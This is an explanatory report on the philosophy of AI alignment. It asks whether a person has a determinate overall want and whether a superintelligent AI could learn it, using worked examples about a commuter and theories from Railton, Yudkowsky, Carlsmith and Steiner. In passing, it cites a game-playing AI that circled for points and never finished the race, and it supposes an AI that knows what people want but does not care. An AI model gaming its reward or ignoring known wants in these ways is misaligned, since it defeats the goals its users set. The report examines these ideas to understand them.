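# Is There a Fact About What a Person Wants Overall, and Could a Superintelligent AI Learn It Better Than People Do?

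## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values. People in the field often describe an AI aligned with a single user as one that does what the user wants overall. This description assumes that a person's many desires add up to something an AI could aim at, and that an AI could find out what it is. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute both assumptions.

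Nadia, a hypothetical commuter, wants to live a long time. She drives to work every day, although she knows that people die on the roads and that a train covers the same route. She is also thinking of moving to another city, where she expects to make new friends and, after a few years, to care about different things. What she wants overall may be a long life, in which case driving is a mistake she has never thought through. But she may instead want some mixture of safety, time and comfort, and then driving is not a mistake. The move makes it harder to say what she wants overall, because she will live with the result after some of her wants have changed.

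### Existence, knowledge and action

People who argue about cases like Nadia's tend to treat three questions as one: whether there is a fact about what she wants overall, whether an AI could know it, and whether the AI would act on it.

Whether a fact exists, whether anyone can know it, and whether someone who knows it will act on it are separate questions. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head on the morning he died, and nobody will ever know it, so a fact can exist that nobody can learn. A swindler may understand what his victim wants and do nothing to provide it. Rob Bensinger named a 2013 post on AI after this possibility, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. And if Nadia's case has no single answer, an AI could still know everything there is to know about her, including which answers her life leaves open.

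This report asks whether there is a fact about what Nadia wants, and whether a superintelligent AI could learn it better than people do. Whether the AI would act on what it had learned is a large, separate subject. It matters here only where it affects the fact or the AI's knowledge of it. For instance, an AI that acts on its picture of Nadia may change what she wants.

A question has a *fact of the matter* if some answer to it is correct no matter who asks or how they choose to interpret the evidence. There is a fact of the matter about how tall a hill is, but probably not about whether it is big enough to count as a mountain, since two surveyors can agree on every measurement and still disagree about that. Much of the argument over human wants is about whether asking what Nadia wants overall is more like asking how tall the hill is or asking whether it is a mountain.

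"Better than people do" is also ambiguous, because the people could be Nadia's colleagues, her sister, or Nadia herself. Knowing what she wants better than her colleagues do would be a small achievement. Comparing an AI with Nadia herself is harder, because in most tests what she says or later chooses counts as the correct answer. An AI could do better than her only if there were some standard apart from what she says and does when asked. So whether an AI could know better than Nadia depends on whether there is a fact about what she wants overall, though these are separate questions.

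### Wants, preferences and concepts

A *desire* is a pull towards some state of affairs, such as living long, being home by six, or seeing old friends. A *preference* is a comparison, as when Nadia would rather drive than take the train. Her *overall want* is what she wants all things considered, once something has resolved the conflicts among her particular desires. This definition leaves open what resolves them. It could be her own deliberation, the deliberation of a wiser Nadia, or an outsider's interpretation of her. The positions described later differ mainly on this point.

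Discussions of what a person wants usually refer to three kinds of preferences. *Revealed preferences* are what her choices suggest she wants, so Nadia's daily driving counts as evidence that she values the time it saves. *Stated preferences* are what she says she wants, in Nadia's case a long life. *Idealised preferences* are what she would want with better information and more reflection. Nobody can observe these directly, and they may depend on how the reflection goes. Nadia might reach one conclusion if she reflects before the move and another if she reflects five years after it.

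Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, drew finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), separating six things with which an AI might align: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Instructions make a poor target because people cannot say everything they mean. King Midas asked that whatever he touched should turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Gabriel's modern example is a boat-racing computer game in which an AI agent, trained to maximise its score, went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

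Revealed preferences also have problems, and Gabriel's short version of the paper for DeepMind's website (2020) lists four. Choices can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be "adaptive", meaning that people who live with poverty or discrimination sometimes lower their hopes to spare themselves disappointment. An AI that took such a person's choices at face value would conclude that she wants little. Gabriel proposes that AI systems also respond to people's interests and values. This is a proposal about what AI ought to serve. Whether or not one accepts it, the question of what Nadia wants remains, because what is good for her may differ from anything she wants, even on reflection.

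Most of the difficulties already arise with one person and one AI, the case Gabriel mainly considers when he compares these targets. Combining the wants of many people who disagree is a further problem, and solving it would not show what any one of them wants.

*Superintelligence* usually means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment researchers use *ontology* to mean the set of concepts in which a mind represents the world. A cook and a chemist may both correctly predict when a sauce will thicken, though the cook thinks about flour and heat while the chemist thinks about starch granules that swell and burst. Nobody knows how closely a superintelligent AI's ontology would resemble a human one, or how much a difference would hinder the AI in learning what people want.

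### Utility functions and the money pump

Decision theorists define exactly what it means for a person's preferences to be consistent. Suppose Nadia has three options: keep the car (C), take the train (T) or move to the other city (M). A *utility function* u gives each option a number, so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. If she prefers the move to the train and the train to the car, then u(M) = 3, u(T) = 2 and u(C) = 1 will work. The numbers 100, 50 and 7 would work just as well, because only their order matters so far.

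The sizes of the numbers start to matter when the options involve chance. Let u(C) = 0 and u(M) = 1. If Nadia finds the train for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.6 probability of the move and a 0.4 probability of the car, then u(T) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947) that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few consistency rules, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as that person does.

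Someone with such a function can want a long life and still drive every day. In an invented example, a year of driving is worth 1 unit to Nadia in time saved, dying would be a loss of 10,000 units, and she puts her yearly chance of dying at the wheel at 1 in 20,000. The expected loss is 0.5 units, less than the benefit, so she drives. If she thought the chance was 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be 2 units and she would take the train. Her choice depends on both her wants and her beliefs, so an observer who sees only the choice has to work out both.

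*Transitivity*, the best known of the consistency rules, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Nadia might break it without meaning to if each comparison brought a different consideration to mind. She prefers the train to the car when she thinks of safety, the move to the train when she thinks of novelty, and the car to the move when she thinks of her old friends. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would need u(T) > u(C), u(M) > u(T) and u(C) > u(M), which together make u(C) greater than itself.

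Cyclic preferences also let a trader take a person's money repeatedly. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published this argument, known as the *money pump*, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955). Suppose the three options are vouchers, and Nadia will pay £100 to swap one for another she prefers. She starts with the car and pays a trader £100 to swap it for the train. She then pays £100 to swap the train for the move, and another £100 to swap the move for the car. She now has the voucher she started with and £300 less. Her preferences have not changed, so the trader can start again.

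It is debatable how much this proves, since Nadia could see the third trade coming and turn down the first, and a person who noticed the cycle might make up her mind. But an AI told to bring about whichever option she likes best could not pick one, because for each of the three there is another she likes better. Somebody has to break the cycle, and if the AI does it, the result is partly the AI's decision.

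A utility function also requires *completeness*, which means that for any two options, Nadia must either prefer one or value them equally. Suppose she cannot choose between the car and the move, and still cannot when an extra £100 is attached to the move. If she had valued the two exactly equally, the £100 would have made her prefer the move, so she neither prefers one nor values them equally. Such gaps in her preferences are a less serious problem than cycles, because she can still definitely want some things more than others, such as either option over prison. There could therefore be a fact about what a person wants overall in many matters without a utility function that covers every matter. Showing that human preferences are incoherent would not establish that there is no fact about what a person wants.

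### How the question came into AI alignment

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, before the field existed. In a passage Gabriel quotes, he wrote that people who hand their purposes to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should aim for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so far as their wishes then agreed. The proposal makes sense only if there is a fact about what people would want under those conditions for the AI to find.

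Other researchers worked on *value learning*, in which an AI infers what people want from evidence instead of receiving a finished description. One of its main techniques, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 for agents that behave optimally. Nadia does not always behave optimally, so an AI that studied her would have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. Gabriel pointed out that an even earlier choice is whose behaviour the AI should learn from, and argued that no amount of data about human behaviour is enough by itself to determine what an AI ought to do. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, a post in his value learning series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner doubted that even the exact state of his brain would determine a single account of what he wants.

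The question appeared almost in its present form in June 2024, in a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth). By a "delta" he means a small difference in belief that accounts for most of a larger disagreement. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different kinds of mind, learning about the same world, arrive at largely the same concepts. One commenter took the issue to be whether superintelligent AIs could understand what a person wants "overall" at least as well as other people do.

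That commenter thought they could, because there seems to be a fact about what a person wants overall, even if it is hard to predict. Steiner disagreed. He wrote that to a superintelligent AI, people are like thermostats, whose normal behavior is consistent with several accounts of what they want. The commenter ozziegooen expected a smarter system to be able to reason in human terms, whatever terms it used itself, and thought the main question was whether it would want to act on them. Another commenter went further and expected an AI that predicts people well to represent their values fairly explicitly, because assuming that people pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. Wentworth thought it more likely than not that most human concepts would carry over into a strong AI's ontology.

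Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion, expected an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons but much less recognisable ones about human values, because the boundaries of value concepts depend on the inner workings of the minds that hold them. He separately doubted that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend. That doubt is about how an AI acts, and he suspected it accounted for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that he shared the doubt.

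The thread contains four positions, two on whether there is a fact about what a person wants overall and two on how well an AI could learn what people want. Some hold that there is such a fact. Others hold that several readings of a person's wants fit equally well and nothing further decides between them. On the second question, some hold that a capable system would model human wants well even if it used concepts different from ours. Others expect its model to fail in situations unlike those it learned from, especially where no person is present to correct it.

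Whether there is a fact about what a person wants overall is a separate question from how well an AI could model people. Steiner accepts that a smart AI could talk intelligibly with people and predict their behaviour, but denies that this would give it the one true account of their wants. Another participant in the same discussion thought a superintelligence would understand people well enough but be unable to give them what they want, because neither the wants they say they have nor the ones they might endorse after enlightenment form a coherent framework that holds up far outside ordinary human circumstances.

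## The view that there is a fact about what a person wants overall

Steiner compared people, as a superintelligent AI would see them, to thermostats. A commenter in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought the comparison failed because a goal has to apply to situations that have not happened. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and someone warms its sensor with a hairdryer while the rest of the room freezes. Nothing about the thermostat settles whether it now has what it "wanted". There often is an answer for people, since some situations are incompatible with a person's goals, some are necessary for them, and many are neutral.

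Nadia has never been to prison, but ten years in a cell would be incompatible with almost everything she cares about. Having a few people she likes nearby is probably necessary for what she cares about, and the colour of the train seats makes no difference to it. All this is true even if she has never thought about it, and anyone who knew her moderately well would say the same.

Steiner replied that it is easy to say what a goal requires once someone has picked it, but hard to say what a given human's goal is. The commenter granted that human goals are more complicated but still thought there was a fact about them. The commenter seems to be right about prison, because every plausible account of Nadia's goals gives the same answer and nobody has to pick one first. Steiner's point holds for the car and the train, where the answer depends on the goal one assigns to her. The argument therefore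 supports a partial ranking of outcomes, in which prison comes far below the others and some pairs are unranked. This ranking is enough to distinguish Nadia from a thermostat, but it doesn't resolve every conflict among her desires, as an overall want would.

The commenter also denied that an AI would need extra assumptions to interpret people, and supported this with an ancient argument about God and morality. If God declared murder good, it would not become good, so murder is not bad because God declares it bad. Similarly, if an AI's designers declared that Nadia wants survival above all else, that would not make it true. This is an objection to anyone who thinks designers can settle the matter by decree. It has less force against Steiner, who can agree that a decree creates no fact about what Nadia wants, because he doubts that there is a single fact to create or get wrong.

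### Failing to infer a want

Steiner also pointed out that no one can infer a unique combination of wants and degree of rationality from human behaviour. The commenter replied that this result concerned inverse reinforcement learning, which looks only at behaviour, whereas an AI could also use knowledge from evolutionary biology and neuroscience. The commenter also called the result "only an epistemic point" about the difficulty of inferring a person's values from outside, which does not show that the values do not exist.

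Steiner answered only the part about evolution. An observer who knows that natural selection produced Nadia can infer what she probably wants only if the observer already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and nobody can know that until somebody has interpreted some of them. Evidence of this kind can show how well an interpretation of Nadia fits with interpretations of other people and animals, but it cannot supply the first interpretation.

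The commenter's second answer is logically correct, as the example of Caesar's hairs shows. But everyone knows that the fact about Caesar consisted in the hairs on his head. Suppose an observer knew everything about Nadia's behaviour and brain, and several accounts of her wants still fitted equally well. Anyone who insisted that one of them was correct would have to say what made it correct.

### No fact, no alignment problem

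The commenter's third argument is the most ambitious. If there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with that person, and so there would be no alignment problem. People who work on alignment believe the problem exists, so they seem committed to believing that there is a fact about what a person wants overall.

The first step is the weak one. Suppose two readings of Nadia are admissible, meaning each accounts for her beliefs, wants and mistakes as well as any rival. On reading A, she wants a long life above all, and her driving is a mistake. On reading B, she wants a mix of safety, time and comfort, and her driving is reasonable. The invented scores below show how good four outcomes are on each reading, and only their order within a column matters.

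| Outcome | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia takes the train | 8 | 6 |
| Nadia keeps driving | 5 | 8 |
| An AI empties her bank account | 2 | 1 |
| An AI kills her | 0 | 0 |

The readings differ on whether Nadia prefers the train or the car, and if nothing else decides between them, there is no fact about which she wants overall. On every admissible reading, she prefers both to losing her savings and ranks death last. An AI that kills her is therefore misaligned with her, whether or not one of the readings is correct. Philosophers often treat vague words in a similar way. A man with three hairs on his head is bald wherever one draws the line, so he is bald even if no line is the right one.

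The alignment problem thus remains even if there is no single fact about what Nadia wants overall. Steiner would go further and say that the lack of a unique answer is one reason the problem is hard. He holds that an AI needs extra assumptions, or some higher-level process, to narrow down how it interprets people, and he says he might call supplying these "solving the alignment problem".

According to this reply, each side is right about some cases. Those who believe there is a fact are right about the cases that matter most to people who worry about catastrophe, because Nadia does not want an AI to kill or rob her. Steiner is right about the car and the train, and about every other choice on which admissible readings differ. How many of these choices an AI faces depends on its task. An AI that books Nadia's tickets can mostly stay within what the readings agree on, but one that redesigned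 her city would have to decide many questions on which they differ.

The reply also works only if some readings are ruled out. On a third reading, Nadia wants to die, and she has made a mistake every time she stopped at a red light. This reading fits everything she has done if we attribute enough mistakes to her. If it is admissible, killing her is no longer bad on every reading, and the reply fails. So someone who denies that there is a single fact about what Nadia wants overall still has to hold that some readings of her are wrong, and has to explain why.

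### Ideal advisors

Moral philosophers have the most developed accounts of what could make it true that a person wants something overall. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (who posts as crazy88) traced the reasoning behind these accounts in a post revised in 2013. A man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. He wants to drink what is in the glass, but he would not want to if he knew what it was, so it seems better to ask what he would want with full information. But someone on her way to the cinema should look up when the film starts, and a fully informed version of her would not want to look it up because she would already know. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to do.

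In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. David Lewis held in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. David Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis requires the person only to be able to imagine the options accurately, not to know every truth.

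Brandt and Railton were mainly giving accounts of what is good for a person. But on theories of this type, a thing is good for someone because she would want it under the right conditions, so the theories can be adapted into accounts of what she wants overall. The main change concerns self-sacrifice. A fully informed Nadia might want to give her sister a kidney even though it would do Nadia herself no good. An account of what she wants overall can include this want, which philosophers defining her good have to set aside.

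On an ideal-advisor account, the fact about what Nadia wants overall is a fact about what a changed Nadia would say. This fact is no more mysterious than the fact that a glass would break if someone dropped it. Suppose the changed Nadia knows the true risk of driving, vividly imagines the train at eight in the morning, and would tell the actual Nadia to take the train. Then driving is a mistake by Nadia's own standards, even if the actual Nadia never finds out.

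### Extrapolating one person's wants

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humanity as a whole. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson apply it to a single person and call the result Personal CEV. Yudkowsky described how it might work in a comment on their post. The AI watches a man and builds a model that predicts his decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that he will drink the bleach. The AI then separates the man's beliefs from his ultimate values within the model, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The revised model predicts that he would choose water.

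The procedure depends on separating beliefs from values. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an accurate model of a person would be messy, and that more knowledge and time would not be enough to derive a consistent set of values from it.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, gave reasons for starting from extrapolated wants anyway. People have wants about their wants, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. They sometimes drop one of two conflicting preferences when they notice the conflict, so extrapolation may remove contradictions in their present choices. Extrapolation would also leave room for people to improve, whereas an AI that served their present wants might fix those wants in place.

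Muehlhauser and Williamson see an important difference between Personal CEV and the philosophers' theories. Railton was trying to say what a person's good is, so his account has to give plausible answers in every case. Personal CEV is a method an AI could use to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to someone, and it can be useful without being perfect. This protects it from some objections, but a method for finding a fact presupposes that there is one and does not explain what it consists in. If Personal CEV is to supply the fact as well, then whatever the extrapolation produces has to be what the person wants, and the objections to Railton apply in full.

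### Values as hidden variables

In 2024 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proposed a different account, in which people learn what they value much as they learn about other things they cannot observe directly. In their view, feelings of reward, such as pleasure or satisfaction, are evidence about a person's values, not the values themselves. In statistical terms, values are hidden variables that the brain estimates from the rewards it receives.

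Suppose Nadia does not know whether she cares more about novelty or about her old friends, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. She spends a weekend in the other city and feels flat. She thinks she had a 0.6 chance of feeling flat if old friends matter more to her, and a 0.2 chance if novelty does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that old friends matter more rises to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75. On Monday she discovers that she had been coming down with flu, which would have made her feel flat in either case. The weekend is therefore no longer evidence, and the probability returns to 0.5. A person can discount the pleasure of a drug for the same reason, because the drug would cause it whatever she values.

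This fits the ordinary experience of learning that one never really wanted something, and it explains how a person can be wrong about her own values. The weak point is that the 0.6 and the 0.2 express an assumption about how feelings depend on values. With other numbers, the same weekend would have led Nadia to another conclusion. Perhaps the human brain contains a fixed assumption of this sort, in which case there is a fact about what it would conclude from a given history of rewards. But a brain can estimate a variable that doesn't stand for anything. Wentworth and Lorell compared the reality of values to that of Harry Potter, which suggests that some questions about a person's values have answers and others may not. It is true that Harry Potter has a scar on his forehead, but there is no fact about his blood type, because the books leave it open.

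Muehlhauser and Helm had earlier suggested where in the brain something like a hidden utility function might be. Neuroscientists distinguish a "model-free" system, which repeats whatever worked before, from a "model-based" one, which works out where an action will lead. If Nadia drives out of habit while her model-based system ranks the train higher, her choices could be inconsistent even though one part of her brain has consistent preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm said only that this may be true, and the same chapter reports that brains usually encode value relative to a shifting reference point, such as whether the person already owns the thing. They also chose the model-based system partly because people would endorse it on reflection, and the other systems are "blind" and "stupid" by comparison. So even this account uses reflection to help determine which part of the brain holds the person's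 real preferences, which makes it less independent of ideal advisors than it first appears.

### Whether one advisor could know every life

An ideal advisor has to know what Nadia's possible lives would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible, and Connie Rosati developed related criticisms in 1995. Sobel later used first kisses as an illustration. To compare all the first kisses a person might have had, the advisor would need to know what each would have been like, but someone who has already had several can no longer experience another as a first kiss. Nadia's advisor has a similar problem with the move, because she cannot know from the inside both what it is like never to have left home and what it is like to have lived in six cities.

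One remedy is for the advisor to live each life in turn, lose her memory after each, and recover all the memories at the end. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel objected that remembering a life after a hundred others may be so unlike living it that the advisor misjudges it, and that the process might drive her mad. He also raised two problems that do not depend on amnesia. Nadia's point of view changes over time, so the advisor for Nadia at thirty may disagree with the advisor for Nadia at fifty. And an advisor accustomed to a nearly perfect existence might see Nadia's ordinary life as Nadia would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Nadia would be better off dead.

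Yudkowsky replied that the AI need not live the lives. It could compare them using an abstract model, which would have nothing to forget and could not go insane. He also doubted that the person who has lived a life is always the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he did not want an AI to give him any for that reason. He suspected that the advisor prefers death because of a habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current position, with losses counting about twice as much as gains or a little more. Extrapolation would have to remove that habit anyway, because it produces inconsistent choices. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how a process without experiences could correctly value the experiences of someone who has them.

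The heroin example is persuasive because nearly everyone agrees that addiction corrupts a person's judgement. But moving to another city also changes what Nadia values, and she may well come to see her former reluctance as timidity. If the AI always judges future values by present ones, it must discount what she learns there along with what the addict "learns" from heroin. Otherwise, it needs some way to distinguish learning from corruption.

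Muehlhauser and Williamson preferred to replace the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates several versions of Nadia, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, and when the advisors at thirty and fifty disagree, the parliament can vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson thought this avoided all of Sobel's objections except the last. They also noted that the members may misjudge lives that none of them has lived, and that if most of Nadia's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane.

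Voting has a further problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that the parliament has three members. One ranks the move first, then the train, then the car. Another ranks the train first, then the car, then the move. The last ranks the car first, then the move, then the train. By two votes to one, they prefer the train to the car, the move to the train, and the car to the move. This is the same cycle that made Nadia vulnerable to the money pump, even though each member's preferences are consistent. If they vote on the car and the train first and put the winner against the move, the move wins. If they start with the train and the move, the car wins.

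Trading might break the cycle if some members care more than others, but then someone must decide how to compare the strength of one member's preferences with another's. A commenter on the post asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts it as a final solution to disagreements between people. If the aim is to help an AI make sensible guesses, a rough answer is that a parliament may do better than any single advisor. But if the parliament's decision is supposed to be what Nadia wants, the question is serious, because changing the order of business would change what she wants.

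### Why idealise at all

David Enoch attacked the idea at an earlier point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time does not depend on what it shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have that reason to improve it. Enoch thinks that desires raise the same problem. If what is good for a person depends on her desires, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires before consulting them. And if there is an independent truth about what is good for her that the improved desires track, then those desires do not make it true.

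The argument also applies to what Nadia wants. If she has an overall want before anyone idealises her, the advisor only detects it, and nobody has yet said what that want is. If she has none, we need a reason to call the advisor's answer hers.

Sobel thinks the justification is simple. A desire that rests on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it really is. The informed Nadia wants the actual train, while the uninformed Nadia wants or dreads one she has imagined. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can have good reasons for these precautions without knowing or assuming which flavour will win. The precautions help her to get right an existing fact about what each flavour is like for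 her, and the winner then depends on how much she likes each one. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, also thinks that a theory on which a person's good depends on her attitudes must idealise them, though not in the way that most such theorists suppose.

Sobel's reply seems sound for ignorance about the options, which covers bleach, the risk of driving and much else in Nadia's case. It also answers the objection that advisor theorists rig the conditions to get the answers they like. But the person in the ice-cream test presumably wanted to enjoy her ice cream all along, and the test helps her do that. Nadia might know exactly what life in both cities would be like, including how her evenings would feel, and still be torn between novelty and old friends. That knowledge would correct her mistakes about the options, but it need not settle how much weight she should give to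 each thing she cares about.

### Which idealisation counts

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines what information leaves unsettled. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept an idealising view, imagines a robot called Clippy, which has a separate part of its program that tells it to maximise paperclips. Someone could make Clippy cleverer and check that the instruction is still there. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such part, and that each person is a tangle of beliefs, habits and cares from which idealisation is supposed to produce a clear set of values. If so, nobody can require idealisation to leave a person's values unchanged, because there is no clear set of values beforehand to compare with the result.

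He considers several ways of choosing the procedure. One is to give the person full information and let her decide, but a being with full information might be so unlike her that she could not understand what it wanted or why. Another is to use the procedure she favours. But she may favour none, or be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the move, and it is not obvious why her views about reflection should overrule her other wants. A third is to ask which procedure she would favour if she were idealised, but that is circular. A process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also convince her that she now saw the truth.

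The choice of procedure matters because a person can reach different settled views by reflecting in a different order. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much Nadia values novelty compared with staying near her old friends. She starts at 0.5 and will move away if she settles above that. She will have two long conversations. Her aunt, who has lived in five countries, will tell her truthfully that most people who stay put do so out of habit and regret it. An old friend will tell her, also truthfully, that the excitement of a new place fades within a year or two and that nobody can replace a friendship of twenty years.

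Each conversation persuades her only if she is fairly open to it. The conversation with the aunt raises the number by 0.3 if it is at least 0.4 when they talk. The one with the friend lowers it by 0.3 if it is at most 0.6.

If Nadia talks to her aunt first, the number goes from 0.5 to 0.8. When her friend then makes his case, she thinks he is describing people who lacked the nerve to leave. The number stays at 0.8, and she moves. If she talks to her friend first, the number falls to 0.2. She then thinks her aunt has never stayed anywhere long enough to miss it, and she doesn't move.

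Nadia starts as the same person in both cases and hears the same true things from the same two people. Hearing them again would not change her mind, because her friend still cannot persuade her at 0.8 and her aunt still cannot persuade her at 0.2. In both cases she is consistent, has made no factual mistakes, and would say that she had thought it through. If what Nadia wants overall is whatever she would settle on after reflection, then she has two different overall wants.

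The numbers are made up, and real people may be less stubborn. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what Nadia wants overall can hope that the two Nadias would converge with enough further reflection. Each could learn that the other exists and that they differ only in the order of their conversations, which ought to make both less sure of themselves. Carlsmith accepts that many procedures might lead to roughly the same place, but nobody has run the experiment. The idea of full information doesn't imply convergence, so it would have to be established by studying how people reflect. Muehlhauser and Helm listed how to extrapolate a person's values to a unique final set as an open question.

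One could also accept the divergence and keep what the two Nadias share. Neither wants to be lonely or in debt, and neither wants an AI to make the decision by locking her in her flat. Carlsmith similarly thinks it unlikely that many of his own idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a rule based on such agreement for humanity as a whole. The AI acts on what most people's extrapolated selves would agree on, which might include not being turned into paperclips but not the best pizza toppings. Applied to one person, the rule would be that the AI acts where her possible reflections agree and leaves the rest to her.

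This allows that there is a fact about what Nadia wants in a great many cases, but gives up the claim that there is one about the move. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot always defer to the selves they would become under ideal conditions and must partly create themselves, "often in the here and now". If that is right, an AI that knew Nadia perfectly, and knew she was about to have lunch with her aunt, might predict that she will move. But it would be predicting how she will make up her mind, and until she does, there may be no fact about whether she wants to move overall.

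## The view that several readings of a person's wants fit equally well

Nadia has not made up her mind about moving, so it is easy to doubt that she has an overall want. Steiner extends this doubt to people with settled habits and firm opinions. He thinks an observer who knew every physical fact about such a person could still describe her wants in several ways, and nothing would make one of these descriptions the correct one.

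### What a thermostat wants

A simple thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial, and a switch that turns on the furnace when the sensor reads below the setting. It is natural to say that the thermostat wants the house to be at 20 degrees. In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner imagines that someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs. The bedrooms go cold, but the thermostat does nothing because its sensor is downstairs. It now behaves as if it wants only the downstairs to be warm. Steiner later added more candidates in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. The thermostat might want only its own sensor to be at the set temperature, or it might want the whole world to be. If it breaks, one could say that it has changed its mind or that it would want to be repaired.

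Each time we revise the description to cover a new situation, it gets closer to a description of the physics. Eventually we say that the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. At that point the word "wants" adds nothing to the wiring diagram. Steiner concludes that once we know all the physical facts, asking what the thermostat really wants mistakes a feature of our description for a feature of the device.

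He then applies the same steps to himself. In the environment of his ancestors, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. But he eats Doritos when offered them, so a better description is that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into him, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin, and anatomy and chemistry would then best predict his behavior. Steiner thinks the first description was useful in one environment and failed in another, not that the Doritos revealed what he had wanted all along. He says that to the superintelligent AI, "we are the thermostat", because he denies that any level of detail is the one at which a person's true values are found.

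The comparison also explains how an AI could deal successfully with people without determining what they want. Most of us use thermostats for years without deciding whether a thermostat's goal is to control the temperature of its sensor or of the room, because the answer makes no difference in a normal house.

Unlike thermostats, people can ask themselves what they want. A commenter on the earlier post argued that a good model of people's desires must include this ability to introspect. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thought introspection was better at producing talk than a ranking of states of the world. He added that dividing a mind into a part that introspects and other parts is itself a choice about how to describe it.

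Another commenter doubted that anyone who modelled people as complicated thermostats could predict that one of them would write a post about people being complicated thermostats. Steiner suggested that a model made of several psychological parts might reproduce everything people say about wanting, even though no single part stood for a want. The commenter replied with an example from chess. Someone who knows only that Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a random opponent, without being able to predict any of his moves. To predict the win from a model of the mechanism, they would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov.

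The chess example is a good reason to think that talk of wants refers to something real, since such talk gives correct predictions with very little calculation. It is a weaker reason to think that there is one correct description of a person's wants, because the rules of chess define winning in advance and nothing similar defines success in Nadia's commute.

### Which acts are the mistakes

Steiner used his own driving as an example. If his goal is to survive, then driving is irrational, and he does it because it is common in his culture and he has no good intuitive feel for statistics. But one could also say that he judges the risk well and has a more complicated goal than survival. The choice between these readings also affects how an interpreter should judge his other acts.

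Suppose again that a year of driving saves Nadia time worth 1 unit and carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. Let L be the number of units she would lose by dying, which nobody can observe directly. The expected loss from driving is L/20,000, so driving makes sense by her own standards if L is below 20,000. Suppose she also pays an extra 2 units a year for a safer car that halves the risk. This lowers her expected loss by L/40,000, so the purchase makes sense only if L is above 80,000.

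No value of L makes both acts sensible. L might be 100,000 if she mainly wants a long life (reading A), and 10,000 if she wants a mix of safety, time and comfort (reading B).

| What Nadia does | Reading A (L = 100,000) | Reading B (L = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to work | Gains 1, expected loss 5: a mistake | Gains 1, expected loss 0.5: sensible |
| Pays for the safer car | Costs 2, saves 2.5: sensible | Costs 2, saves 0.25: a mistake |

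On reading A, Nadia is careful when she buys a car but careless about a daily risk she has grown used to. On reading B, she judges the daily risk correctly but let a salesman frighten her when she bought the car. She makes one mistake on each reading, so we can't choose between them by counting mistakes.

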